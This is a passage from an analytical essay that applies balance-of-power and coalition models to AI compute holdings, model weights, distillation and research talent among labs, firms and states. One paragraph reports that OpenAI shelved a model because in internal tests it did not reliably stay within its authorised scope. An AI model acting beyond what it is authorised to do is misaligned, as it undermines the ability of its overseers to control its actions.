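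If DeepMind is at the bottom of its interval, it has 1,008,000 H100e and the five laboratories together have 5,552,000. OpenAI and DeepMind then have 2,751,000, just under half, so they no longer win as a pair, but OpenAI and Anthropic now do, with 2,933,000. Anthropic takes exactly the position DeepMind had, and Anthropic's Banzhaf index rises to 2/7 although it has no more chips. If DeepMind has between 1,058,000 and 1,322,000, both pairs win, and OpenAI's index rises to 5/13.

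The same test can be repeated with one laboratory at the low or high end of its interval and the other four at their medians. Six of these ten variations change the list of winning coalitions, but neither of the two for SpaceXAI does.

Some large uncertainties in the compute estimates do not change which coalitions win. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts and its own at 1.9. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, and reports of cloud spending in 2025 suggest a much wider gap, with Anthropic spending 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. But if Anthropic's compute was also 42 per cent of OpenAI's, or about 730,000 H100e, the same coalitions would win as at the median estimate.

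Changing one figure at a time is a crude test, because errors in the figures are linked. Any chips that Google rents to Anthropic are unavailable to DeepMind, so a mistake about those rentals would make one lab's figure too high and the other's too low.

Counting by user also requires deciding what counts as use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks its figure for OpenAI probably excludes those chips. They may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Adding only 15 per cent to OpenAI's holding would let OpenAI and Anthropic win as a pair. Epoch AI counts the comparable chips for Anthropic because Anthropic pays for them. Either developer may be unable to move such chips to research, which is a good reason to exclude them if the contest is over who can train the best model.

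### Choosing the players

Including only these five laboratories is a modelling choice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says it covers only American developers largely because its researchers know that industry better, and that the leading Chinese laboratories would in principle belong on the list. A sixth player with more than 525,000 H100e would stop OpenAI and DeepMind from winning as a pair, because it would raise the total without adding to their holdings. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100e. That would be enough if the companies acted as one player and put most of it into frontier AI, but both conditions are doubtful.

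A coalition of all five laboratories might also face everyone else in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The five laboratories would have 38 per cent of the first total and 51 per cent of the second, so whether they could beat the rest depends on the installation time.

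But the remaining chips are divided among smaller developers, other cloud customers, recommender systems for advertising and much else, and nobody could commit them all to a common purpose. Treating their users as a single actor assumes that they have already formed a coalition.

### Counting by owner

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the company that provides them. If the players are the same five developers and each is credited with everything its company owns, Google has about 4.98 million H100e, Meta 2.31 million and SpaceX 0.55 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have almost nothing.

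Google then has nearly two thirds of the total and wins alone. The other four are all inessential, including OpenAI, which had the most compute in the count by user. If only chips already running are counted, Google has 3.42 million and Meta has 1.72 million, and Google still wins.

This is a strange set of players for a count by owner, because it leaves out most of the large owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Rounded to the nearest tenth of a million, Epoch AI's estimates for them give these holdings:

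| Owner | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 |
| Amazon | 2.5 |
| Meta | 2.3 |
| Oracle | 1.0 |

The total is 14.2 million chips, so a coalition needs more than 7.1 million to win. Google wins with any one of Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, and those three together can beat Google. Oracle is in none of the four minimal winning coalitions. It comes closest to making a difference in a coalition with Microsoft and Amazon, which has 6.9 million. Google's Banzhaf index is 1/2, well above its 35 per cent share of the chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have 1/6 each and Oracle's is zero.

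Epoch AI is less sure about Oracle than about the other four because fewer analysts have estimated its purchases. But Oracle would need more than 1.4 million H100e to become essential, about 40 per cent more than its estimated holding.

Oracle becomes essential much more easily if the model adds players. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, owns about 0.85 million H100e, and SpaceX owns about 0.55 million. If both join the model, the total rises to 15.6 million and a coalition needs more than 7.8 million. Google and Amazon, with 7.5 million between them, no longer win as a pair, but they win if Oracle, CoreWeave or SpaceX joins them. Each of the seven companies, including Oracle, is now essential, although the holdings of the five hyperscalers have not changed.

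It is hard to decide where a list of owners should end. About a quarter of Nvidia's chips by computing power belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, Tesla and others. Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of this group. Large holdings can also have several owners. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger data centre near Memphis. An owner may also pledge a data centre as security for a loan. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally because it wants to know which companies control the chips, and it warns against using its figures to value the companies' assets.

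### Counting by host country

When the players are states and each is credited with the chips on its territory, the United States wins alone and no other state is essential. It has 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, against about 10 per cent for China. IFP puts the American share at roughly 75 per cent, which gives the same result.

Taken literally, the Niou–Ordeshook theorem would then imply that no other state can be sure of surviving. This is implausible for China, which has nuclear weapons and a large army. Chips may still be decisive in a narrower contest, such as the race to develop the most capable AI, but then "survival" has to mean staying in that contest.

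The American majority also limits what the other states can achieve by pooling. GZERO Media reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has invited countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment so that they depend less on the United States and China. All countries outside those two together host about 18 per cent of the compute. A coalition of all of them would be stronger than China but could not block the United States, even if China joined. The coalition might still achieve the separate aim of reducing its members' dependence on American cloud companies.

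Chinese companies have a larger share of data centres than of chips. The same GZERO Media article describes an Oxford University report in which American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Chinese companies thus run 30 per cent of these 132 hubs, although they own only about 5 per cent of the chips. One likely reason is that each hub counts once, however many chips it holds. The Oxford report also groups hubs by the operator's nationality, not by location.

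A chip's location is weak evidence of who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own country shares, because customers can use many of the systems remotely through cloud services. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies reportedly rent American chips outside China.

### Who can redirect or cut off the chips

The Oxford researchers separate three things that a single national total combines: which country the chips are in, which country's cloud company operates them, and which country's firm supplied them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. If it rented Nvidia chips from Oracle in a third country, the host government could cut off the electricity or seize the building. The American government could order Oracle to end the rental or stop Nvidia from selling replacements, although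 stopping sales wouldn't disable the chips already installed. ByteDance would be the only one of these actors using the chips, but it would have the least power to keep them running.

Chips that Oracle owns and ByteDance uses in a third country are credited to Oracle in a count by owner, to ByteDance in a count by user, and to the third country in a count by host country. Each method counts every chip once. Crediting a chip to everyone who can stop it from working would be a mistake, because the holdings would add up to more chips than exist. One government can gain the power to stop a chip without any other actor losing it.

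The same question arises when rival laboratories rent computing capacity from each other, even with no foreign government involved. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two data centres near Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for another 110,000 chips from October 2026. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, and Meta has signed a deal to rent from Google.

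Colossus 1 provides about 280,000 H100e. Applying the lease to the holdings of December 2025 shows its effect, but only as an illustration, because SpaceX's whole fleet had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. If SpaceX could take the site back whenever it chose, the chips would still count toward SpaceXAI's holding, and the seven minimal winning coalitions would not change.

If Anthropic could keep the site even in a conflict with SpaceX, Anthropic would have 1,470,000 H100e and SpaceXAI 335,000. OpenAI and Anthropic would then win as a pair, and so would OpenAI and DeepMind. The Banzhaf indices would be:

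| Laboratory | SpaceX controls Colossus 1 | Anthropic controls Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2/7 (29%) | 5/13 (38%) |
| DeepMind | 2/7 (29%) | 3/13 (23%) |
| Anthropic | 1/7 (14%) | 3/13 (23%) |
| Meta | 1/7 (14%) | 1/13 (8%) |
| SpaceXAI | 1/7 (14%) | 1/13 (8%) |

Neither OpenAI nor Meta is part of the lease, but OpenAI gains slightly more than Anthropic because it can now win with either of two partners, where before it had only one. Meta loses as much as SpaceXAI.

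Perhaps neither company could use the site against the other's wishes, because SpaceX could turn off the power and Anthropic could get a court to stop SpaceX from using the chips itself. The site would then stand idle whenever the two were on opposite sides. OpenAI and Anthropic would still win, with 2,933,000 H100e against 2,914,000, but this margin is far smaller than the errors in the estimates.

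The result also depends on the size of the site. Epoch AI earlier estimated Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e instead of 280,000. If that is right and Anthropic controls the site, DeepMind and Anthropic also have a majority together. Any two of the three largest laboratories then have a majority, and Meta and SpaceXAI become inessential. Anthropic needs to gain 290,500 H100e for this to happen. Even with the lower estimate, the part of Colossus 2 in the lease may well supply the missing 10,500.

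Whether rented chips should count as the owner's or the user's depends partly on who enforces the rental contract. Wagner's model has no outside authority to enforce agreements, which favors counting them as the owner's. American companies, however, can go to court. An owner that cut off a customer would also lose the rent, which is $15 billion a year in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, and would frighten its other customers. These are good reasons to count by user in a long commercial rivalry. They carry less weight in a short conflict, because the owner can switch off the chips long before a court rules.

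The power to cut off a customer's access to chips is different from the power to use them. CoreWeave could cut OpenAI off from the chips it rents out, but it has no frontier laboratory, so at first it would gain only idle capacity to rent to someone else. In the additive model, a coalition that can stop others from winning can also win, except in a tie. But a company that rents out chips may be able to weaken a rival's coalition without adding anything to its own.

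A laboratory that rents compute can protect itself by renting from several owners. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic is more exposed, because Amazon's Indiana campus provided about 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or two fifths of its compute, at the end of 2025. If Amazon had closed that campus, Anthropic would have had only about 720,000 H100e to train and run its models, but the winning coalitions among the five laboratories would have been the same.

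Companies with their own laboratories can redirect chips without breaking a contract. Google could move compute from advertising and search to DeepMind, and Meta could do the same for its AI division, though this would somewhat hurt the businesses that pay for the chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google had about 2.3 million H100e in running chips that it was not using for the rest of its cloud business, and Meta had about 1.8 million, including what it rented. If the two companies are assigned these amounts in the model and the other three are left unchanged, Google can form a winning coalition with either OpenAI or Meta, and those two each have an index of 3/13. A count of what the laboratories use now therefore probably understates what Google and Meta could bring to a serious contest.

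The American government has authority over all five laboratories and all five hyperscalers. If it were willing to direct how they use their chips, they would no longer be separate actors, and coalitions among them would have only as much power as the government allowed. It has less control over the day-to-day use of the chips than the companies do, and would need their engineers to run a large training job. But forbidding a rental takes much less expertise than training a model, so the government could block a coalition of companies well before it could replace one.

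## Model weights and the capability they carry

Actors buy chips largely to get capable AI models, so a balance-of-power model could measure each actor by the best model it can run. Counting compute instead would miss that actors differ in how much capability they get from it. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and OpenAI used about an eighth as many to train GPT-5, released a month later. GPT-5 still scored higher across a range of tests.

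In this case, an actor holds a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The owner stores the weights as a file, and most of the trouble with using capability as a power resource arises because anyone who has the file can copy it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the obvious candidate for a scale of capability. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α that describes how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The predicted score is

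1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should get half of it right. Two models can have comparable scores without a single benchmark in common, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it gave the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167, the highest in September 2026. It also estimated that the frontier score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

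Only the differences between scores on Epoch AI's index are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, five extra points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

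Adding scores gives a meaningless total because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, while the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 scored 152 and 150. The two Chinese scores add up to 302, far more than GPT-5.5 Pro's 159. But Epoch AI could have subtracted 145 from every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty without changing any predicted test result. The scores would then be 14, 7 and 5, and the Chinese total of 12 would be lower than GPT-5.5 Pro's 14.

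Even a scale with a natural zero would not make it valid to add the capabilities of separate models. Time horizons have a natural zero, but two models that can each complete a one-hour task do not combine into a model that can complete a two-hour task.

### Copying and the maximum rule

If two allies have models scored 167 and 165 and share them, the best model available to either is still the one scored 167. An alliance's capability is therefore the maximum of its members' scores, not their sum.

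Suppose actors E, F, G and H have models scored 167, 165, 160 and 152, and the side with the better model wins. E wins alone, because the other three can pool everything they have and still reach only 165. E doesn't need any of them to win, and adding ten more actors with models scored 165 wouldn't change the result.

If E gives F a copy of its weights, E still has a model scored 167, so it has lost no capability, but it can no longer win without F. When E and F are on opposite sides, both sides have the same best model and neither wins. A winning coalition therefore has to include both, and either can block alone. If E published the weights, any of the four actors could block alone, and only a coalition of all four could win.

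When E gives F a copy of its model weights, total capability rises, because F gains capability and E keeps all of its own. But E is no longer the only holder, and it can't regain that position, since F can keep the file and pass on further copies. A gift of weights can therefore leave the giver's capability unchanged and still take away its ability to win.

An actor with a weaker model also has little to offer in exchange for its safety. In the earlier example, Z survived by giving 30 of its 40 units to the strongest actor. But if G offers E its weaker model, scored 160, E gains nothing, however many copies G supplies. A partial transfer doesn't work well either, because half a file of weights is useless. An owner can, however, offer an older or smaller model instead of its best.

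Unlike chips, weights can be transferred very quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Wagner's objection to Z's rescue was that rivals might respond before the transfer was complete. They would have little chance to do so here, provided the receiver already had chips to run the model.

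As with compute, this rule gives too much weight to a small lead. At 14 points a year, E's two-point lead over F is about seven weeks of progress.

### What a sharing coalition gains

The maximum rule also understates what allies gain from sharing, because models have different strengths. Suppose one ally's model scores 165 on coding and 150 on mathematics, while the other's scores 150 and 165. Applied to their average scores, the rule gives the alliance 157.5, but the allies can use the stronger model for each skill and score 165 on both. The rule still holds for each skill separately.

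This matters more when capability varies widely by skill. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* fits the same kind of statistical model but gives each AI model four abilities instead of one, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A coalition that chose allies by ECI could therefore overlook the one it most needs.

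Allies can also avoid duplicating research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI both use much more for experiments than for final training runs. Suppose two allies have 50 units of compute each and use 30 of them on identical experiments. If they run the experiments once and share the results, they free 30 of their combined 100 units for training a larger model or running more copies. Real laboratories duplicate only some of each other's work, and competitors may not trust each other enough to share useful results.

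Weights do nothing without chips to run them. Lennart Heim of RAND made this point in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, where he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it has far more AI chips. Chinese models did not catch up on the ECI. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind. But Heim's argument about chips does not depend on his forecast, because a country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run.

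Capability and compute together measure an actor's AI workforce, with capability setting its quality and compute its size. An actor with excellent weights and few chips might solve a few hard problems, but it couldn't automate an economy. The number of chips needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match frontier performance within a year or less.

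### Open release and licensed access

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can download and run the model. This gives all of these actors the same minimum capability. That minimum is lower when the best open models are further behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't publish their weights.

Between January and late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight ECI points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. If five points still correspond to a doubling of time horizon, as they did around the ECI's launch, this gap would mean about a threefold difference in time horizon.

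Epoch AI also put the lag at four months, slightly more than the three-month average it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the frontier model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they instead required the open model to have a higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. That is closer to the lag implied by the frontier's rate of progress, since eight points at 14 points a year takes almost seven months.

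The longer figure seems more reliable because developers can tune models to public benchmarks, and open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it noted that some private tests may run open models through services that degrade their performance. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured cyber capabilities separately and put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

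A single release can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) reports a joint American and British assessment that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. Amodei's claim was about cyber capabilities, so good results on other benchmarks did not refute it.

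The lag may since have grown. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that it could reach nine months, because new American rules limit renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories are trying to stop others from training on their models' answers.

Open release does not change which coalition wins under the maximum rule as long as the best model stays closed. It matters more if small leads have small effects, because it keeps every actor with chips within a year of the leader. It matters even more for ordinary work. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that for many routine tasks cheaper models are capable enough and can cost up to 50 times less. Comparing the best models is therefore a poor way to judge who has an advantage in such tasks.

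The companies that publish weights decide whether the minimum capability available to every actor keeps rising. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. A company that stops publishing new models still cannot recall the ones others have downloaded.

Licensed access spreads capability without spreading weights. The maker runs the model on chips it owns or rents and sends customers the answers, so even a customer with no AI chips can use a frontier model. The maker can also refuse a customer or end the service. As with rented compute, this raises the question of whether to credit the capability to the customer, and in a serious conflict the answer would probably be no. In peacetime, the maker has less control over access than it appears to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI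 slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a Chinese grey market in which resellers offer access to Anthropic's Claude through foreign intermediaries.

Spies can also steal weights outright, which would give the thief the same capability as a gift.

### Distillation

A developer can use a rival's model to improve its own without obtaining the rival's weights. In distillation, the developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the responses. CNAS (2026) points out that this is often legitimate. Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. The dispute is over companies that collect a competitor's responses without permission, which CNAS calls adversarial distillation.

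Training a model on another model's solutions saves compute because finding a solution is harder than imitating one. Frontier laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures. A model trained on another's worked solutions can skip many of the failures. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

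A student model usually performs worse than its teacher, and the gap widens as the student gets smaller. Ho gives results for models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8.

IFP estimated that distillation removes about 6.5 months of the roughly 13-month lead that American laboratories should get from having more compute. As ChinaTalk explains the analysis, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP calculated the 13-month lead from how capability has risen with compute in the past, and based its estimate for distillation on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

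If equal ratios of compute are worth equal amounts of time, a fourfold lead is worth half the time of a 16-fold lead. Distillation would then help Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times their present compute. Ho similarly guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute "several times" without closing it. Both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

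The 13-month estimate is also uncertain. If the lead depended only on training compute, which grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage would amount to about 21 months. A shorter lead is plausible if followers also benefit from better algorithms, because they can then match last year's model with less compute than its developers used.

IFP's result leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. This gives the estimate some support, but other causes could produce the same gap. Followers can buy training data and practice problems for a fraction of what they cost a few months earlier, and they hear about methods that already work. Learning from the leaders in all these ways is probably worth more than 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk.

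Some developers think distillation itself matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. On this view, Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheap, and could pay Chinese experts to write the data if they had to. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits vary widely and are largest for skills that a laboratory has not yet built its own process to train. Cutting off distillation might therefore set Chinese laboratories back by less than 6.5 months once they had adjusted.

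Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such measures. IFP's 13 months would fall near the bottom of that range, but the figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's includes the effect of stricter chip controls.

American laboratories are trying to limit how much competitors can train on their models' outputs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to Anthropic, early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue,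 but it expects attackers to find ways around them. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the finished code and many of the model's actions, and a competitor can train on those even if the reasoning stays hidden.

Distillation makes one actor's progress depend on what another chooses to sell. If F improves by training on the outputs of E's model, E can slow F down by closing its service, without taking any of F's chips or weights. Niou and Ordeshook's model doesn't represent this kind of dependence, because each actor keeps its holdings until it gives them away or loses them in a war.

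### Unreleased models

Rivals can test a public model themselves, but the result is approximate. On Epoch AI's index, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 156 to 167 and the interval for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so the two overlap. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between open and closed models is more precise, probably because many of the errors move all the scores together. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index.

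Only the maker of an unreleased model and any evaluators the maker chooses know what the model can do. Epoch AI's list of models from spring 2026 marks Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives no ECI score for it. Anthropic let Epoch AI and METR test Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Anthropic also has its own version of the ECI, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so outsiders could not directly compare any score it published with the public ones.

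A developer that decides not to release a model still has it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A rival relying on public scores would still have credited OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra's score of 167. That figure would be right if OpenAI could not safely use the newer model, but too low if it could use it under close supervision.

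ChinaTalk estimates that delays before release add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Two months corresponds to a little over two points on the ECI, which would be enough to reverse the order of E and F if F had a newer, unreleased model.

Holding a model back also keeps competitors from distilling it. A ChinaTalk article argues that if American laboratories delayed releases by another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap between them might stay the same or even widen. During the delay, public scores would show no progress at the American frontier.

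## Researchers and data

An actor can have plenty of chips and still fail to develop a leading AI model. Meta's AI division had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), Meta appeared to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If this is right, actors with equal compute can differ considerably in power, and a balance-of-power model that counts only chips will not capture the difference.

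### Whether a small elite decides progress

The argument for counting only the best researchers is that one good idea can improve the use of every chip a laboratory has, and a hundred more researchers of average ability might never have that idea. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute, a researcher who finds a way to get the same results with 1 per cent less compute saves it $100 million a year.

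Some evidence suggests that a few people matter a great deal. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of those ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, but in a headcount his return would be a loss of just one per cent.

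Yang's story is weaker evidence than it seems, because founders become famous only after their companies do well, and Moonshot's models are the work of many people. Meta may also have struggled for other reasons, such as poor management or a bad choice of methods. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as educated entirely in China. Even if that is slightly overstated, a search for China's elite researchers among returnees from American universities would have missed most of the team. A small group may well matter most, but rivals can't reliably tell in advance who belongs to it.

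### Where top researchers work

Studies of AI talent define "top" researchers so differently that their counts range from 100 people to hundreds of thousands. Sheehan and Zhuang took their 100 researchers from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which samples NeurIPS authors. In 2019, 59 per cent of the sample worked at American institutions and 11 per cent at Chinese ones. By 2022 the shares were 42 and 28 per cent, so the United States no longer had the majority it would need to win alone in the additive model.

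Counting only the most elite researchers favours the United States. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines this group as roughly the top 2 per cent and finds that the United States is by far their leading destination. Counting researchers by where they trained favours China, which trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

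More recent conference data rank institutions rather than countries. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation on papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, followed by Google and then two other Chinese universities. This shows that China has several very large research universities, but not which country has more authors, since the other authors may work at hundreds of smaller institutions.

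The broadest count is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a commercial dataset of people who have produced AI research, datasets or models. In 2025 it listed 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The dataset does not cover China. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports a separate count that put China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024. The ratio between the US and Chinese figures, about four to one, is probably worthless because different people selected the two groups by different rules. Among NeurIPS authors in 2022, the US lead was three to two.

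BCG (2026) combines each country's share of the top 2,000 researchers, its share of the top 300 institutions, and the number of people whose LinkedIn profiles show AI-related job titles. The last measure probably undercounts China, where LinkedIn closed its local service in 2023.

Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They argue that those countries could therefore recruit many of these researchers for a joint project. But a French researcher at Google in California counts towards the 87 while working for an American company, and a balance-of-power model has to credit that person to one side. Place of work better measures present strength, though origin may indicate who could recruit the person later.

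Migration changes these numbers slowly. Stanford HAI's figures imply that the United States gained a net average of 26 AI authors and inventors a month in 2025, down from 325 a month at the peak in 2022. Even the peak rate would have added less than 2 per cent a year to the number already in the country. Migration therefore hardly affects the balance if everyone in the dataset is equally valuable, but it matters a lot if the people who move are far better than average.

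Rivals can usually find out where a well-known researcher works, but researchers who do not publish are harder to trace. Segal notes that the ability to develop new models, and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, lies mainly in the frontier laboratories. Conference papers are therefore a poor guide to the researchers whom rivals most want to count.

### Hiring people away

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million each. At least two of the recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. Abecassis and colleagues wrote their paper five months after the hiring began, which was too soon to judge whether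 the hiring had worked.

A month after the Scale AI deal, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. The licence was non-exclusive, so Windsurf kept its technology but lost the people Google hired. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of the company.

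When a researcher changes jobs, their labour is conserved because the new employer gains the hours that the old one loses, as in a transfer of chips. But their knowledge spreads the way copied model weights do, since the new employer gains it and former colleagues still have it.

Researchers would be hard to trade for safety in the Niou–Ordeshook model. In the earlier example, Z saved itself by giving V 30 of its 40 units. If those units were researchers, Z could release them from their contracts but could not make them work for V, and the ones V most wanted might refuse. V also has little reason to bargain with Z when it can offer the researchers higher salaries directly. Z's allies can do little about this, since a defensive alliance does not stop people from resigning. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, also voids most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

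Governments have more control over where researchers go, but mostly they can only keep them in or out. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how American visa restrictions and delays from 2018 on left many Chinese researchers unsure whether they could stay. A government that refuses a visa may send a researcher to a rival and gain nothing.

Conquest does not reliably transfer researchers either. Fowler, Dicker and Zhang mention the American and Soviet competition for German experts in the twentieth century in *Is China winning the AI talent race?*. Besides enticing experts, the Soviet Union deported more than 2,000 German specialists in October 1946 to work on rockets, aircraft and other weapons. A conqueror can seize researchers, but it still has to get useful work out of them, which is harder than with seized chips because people can withhold their ideas.

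### Why a team differs from the sum of its members

Even if everyone agrees to move, two research teams may be worth less after they merge. Suppose each member of a team loses 1 per cent of their working time for every colleague they have to coordinate with. In a team of 20, each loses 19 per cent, so the team does the work of 16.2 people who need no coordination. Two separate teams do the work of 32.4. If they merge, each of the 40 members loses 39 per cent, and the merged team does the work of only 24.4. Laboratories avoid much of this loss by dividing the work among small groups, but allies also have to reconcile different software and methods, and may repeat each other's experiments.

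Teams with different skills can also be worth more together than apart. Training a frontier model takes people who understand learning algorithms, people who understand data, and engineers who can keep a cluster of chips running. A serious weakness in any of these skills delays the whole project. If one ally lacks the engineers and the other lacks the data specialists, neither may be able to train a good model alone, but they can together. The best rule for combining their staff is then closer to taking the minimum across skills than to adding up the people.

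This may be part of what "critical mass" means. It also makes a partial hire hard to value. Google hired only some of Windsurf's staff, for example, and neither those who left nor those who stayed were necessarily as valuable as they had been together.

### When AI does part of the research

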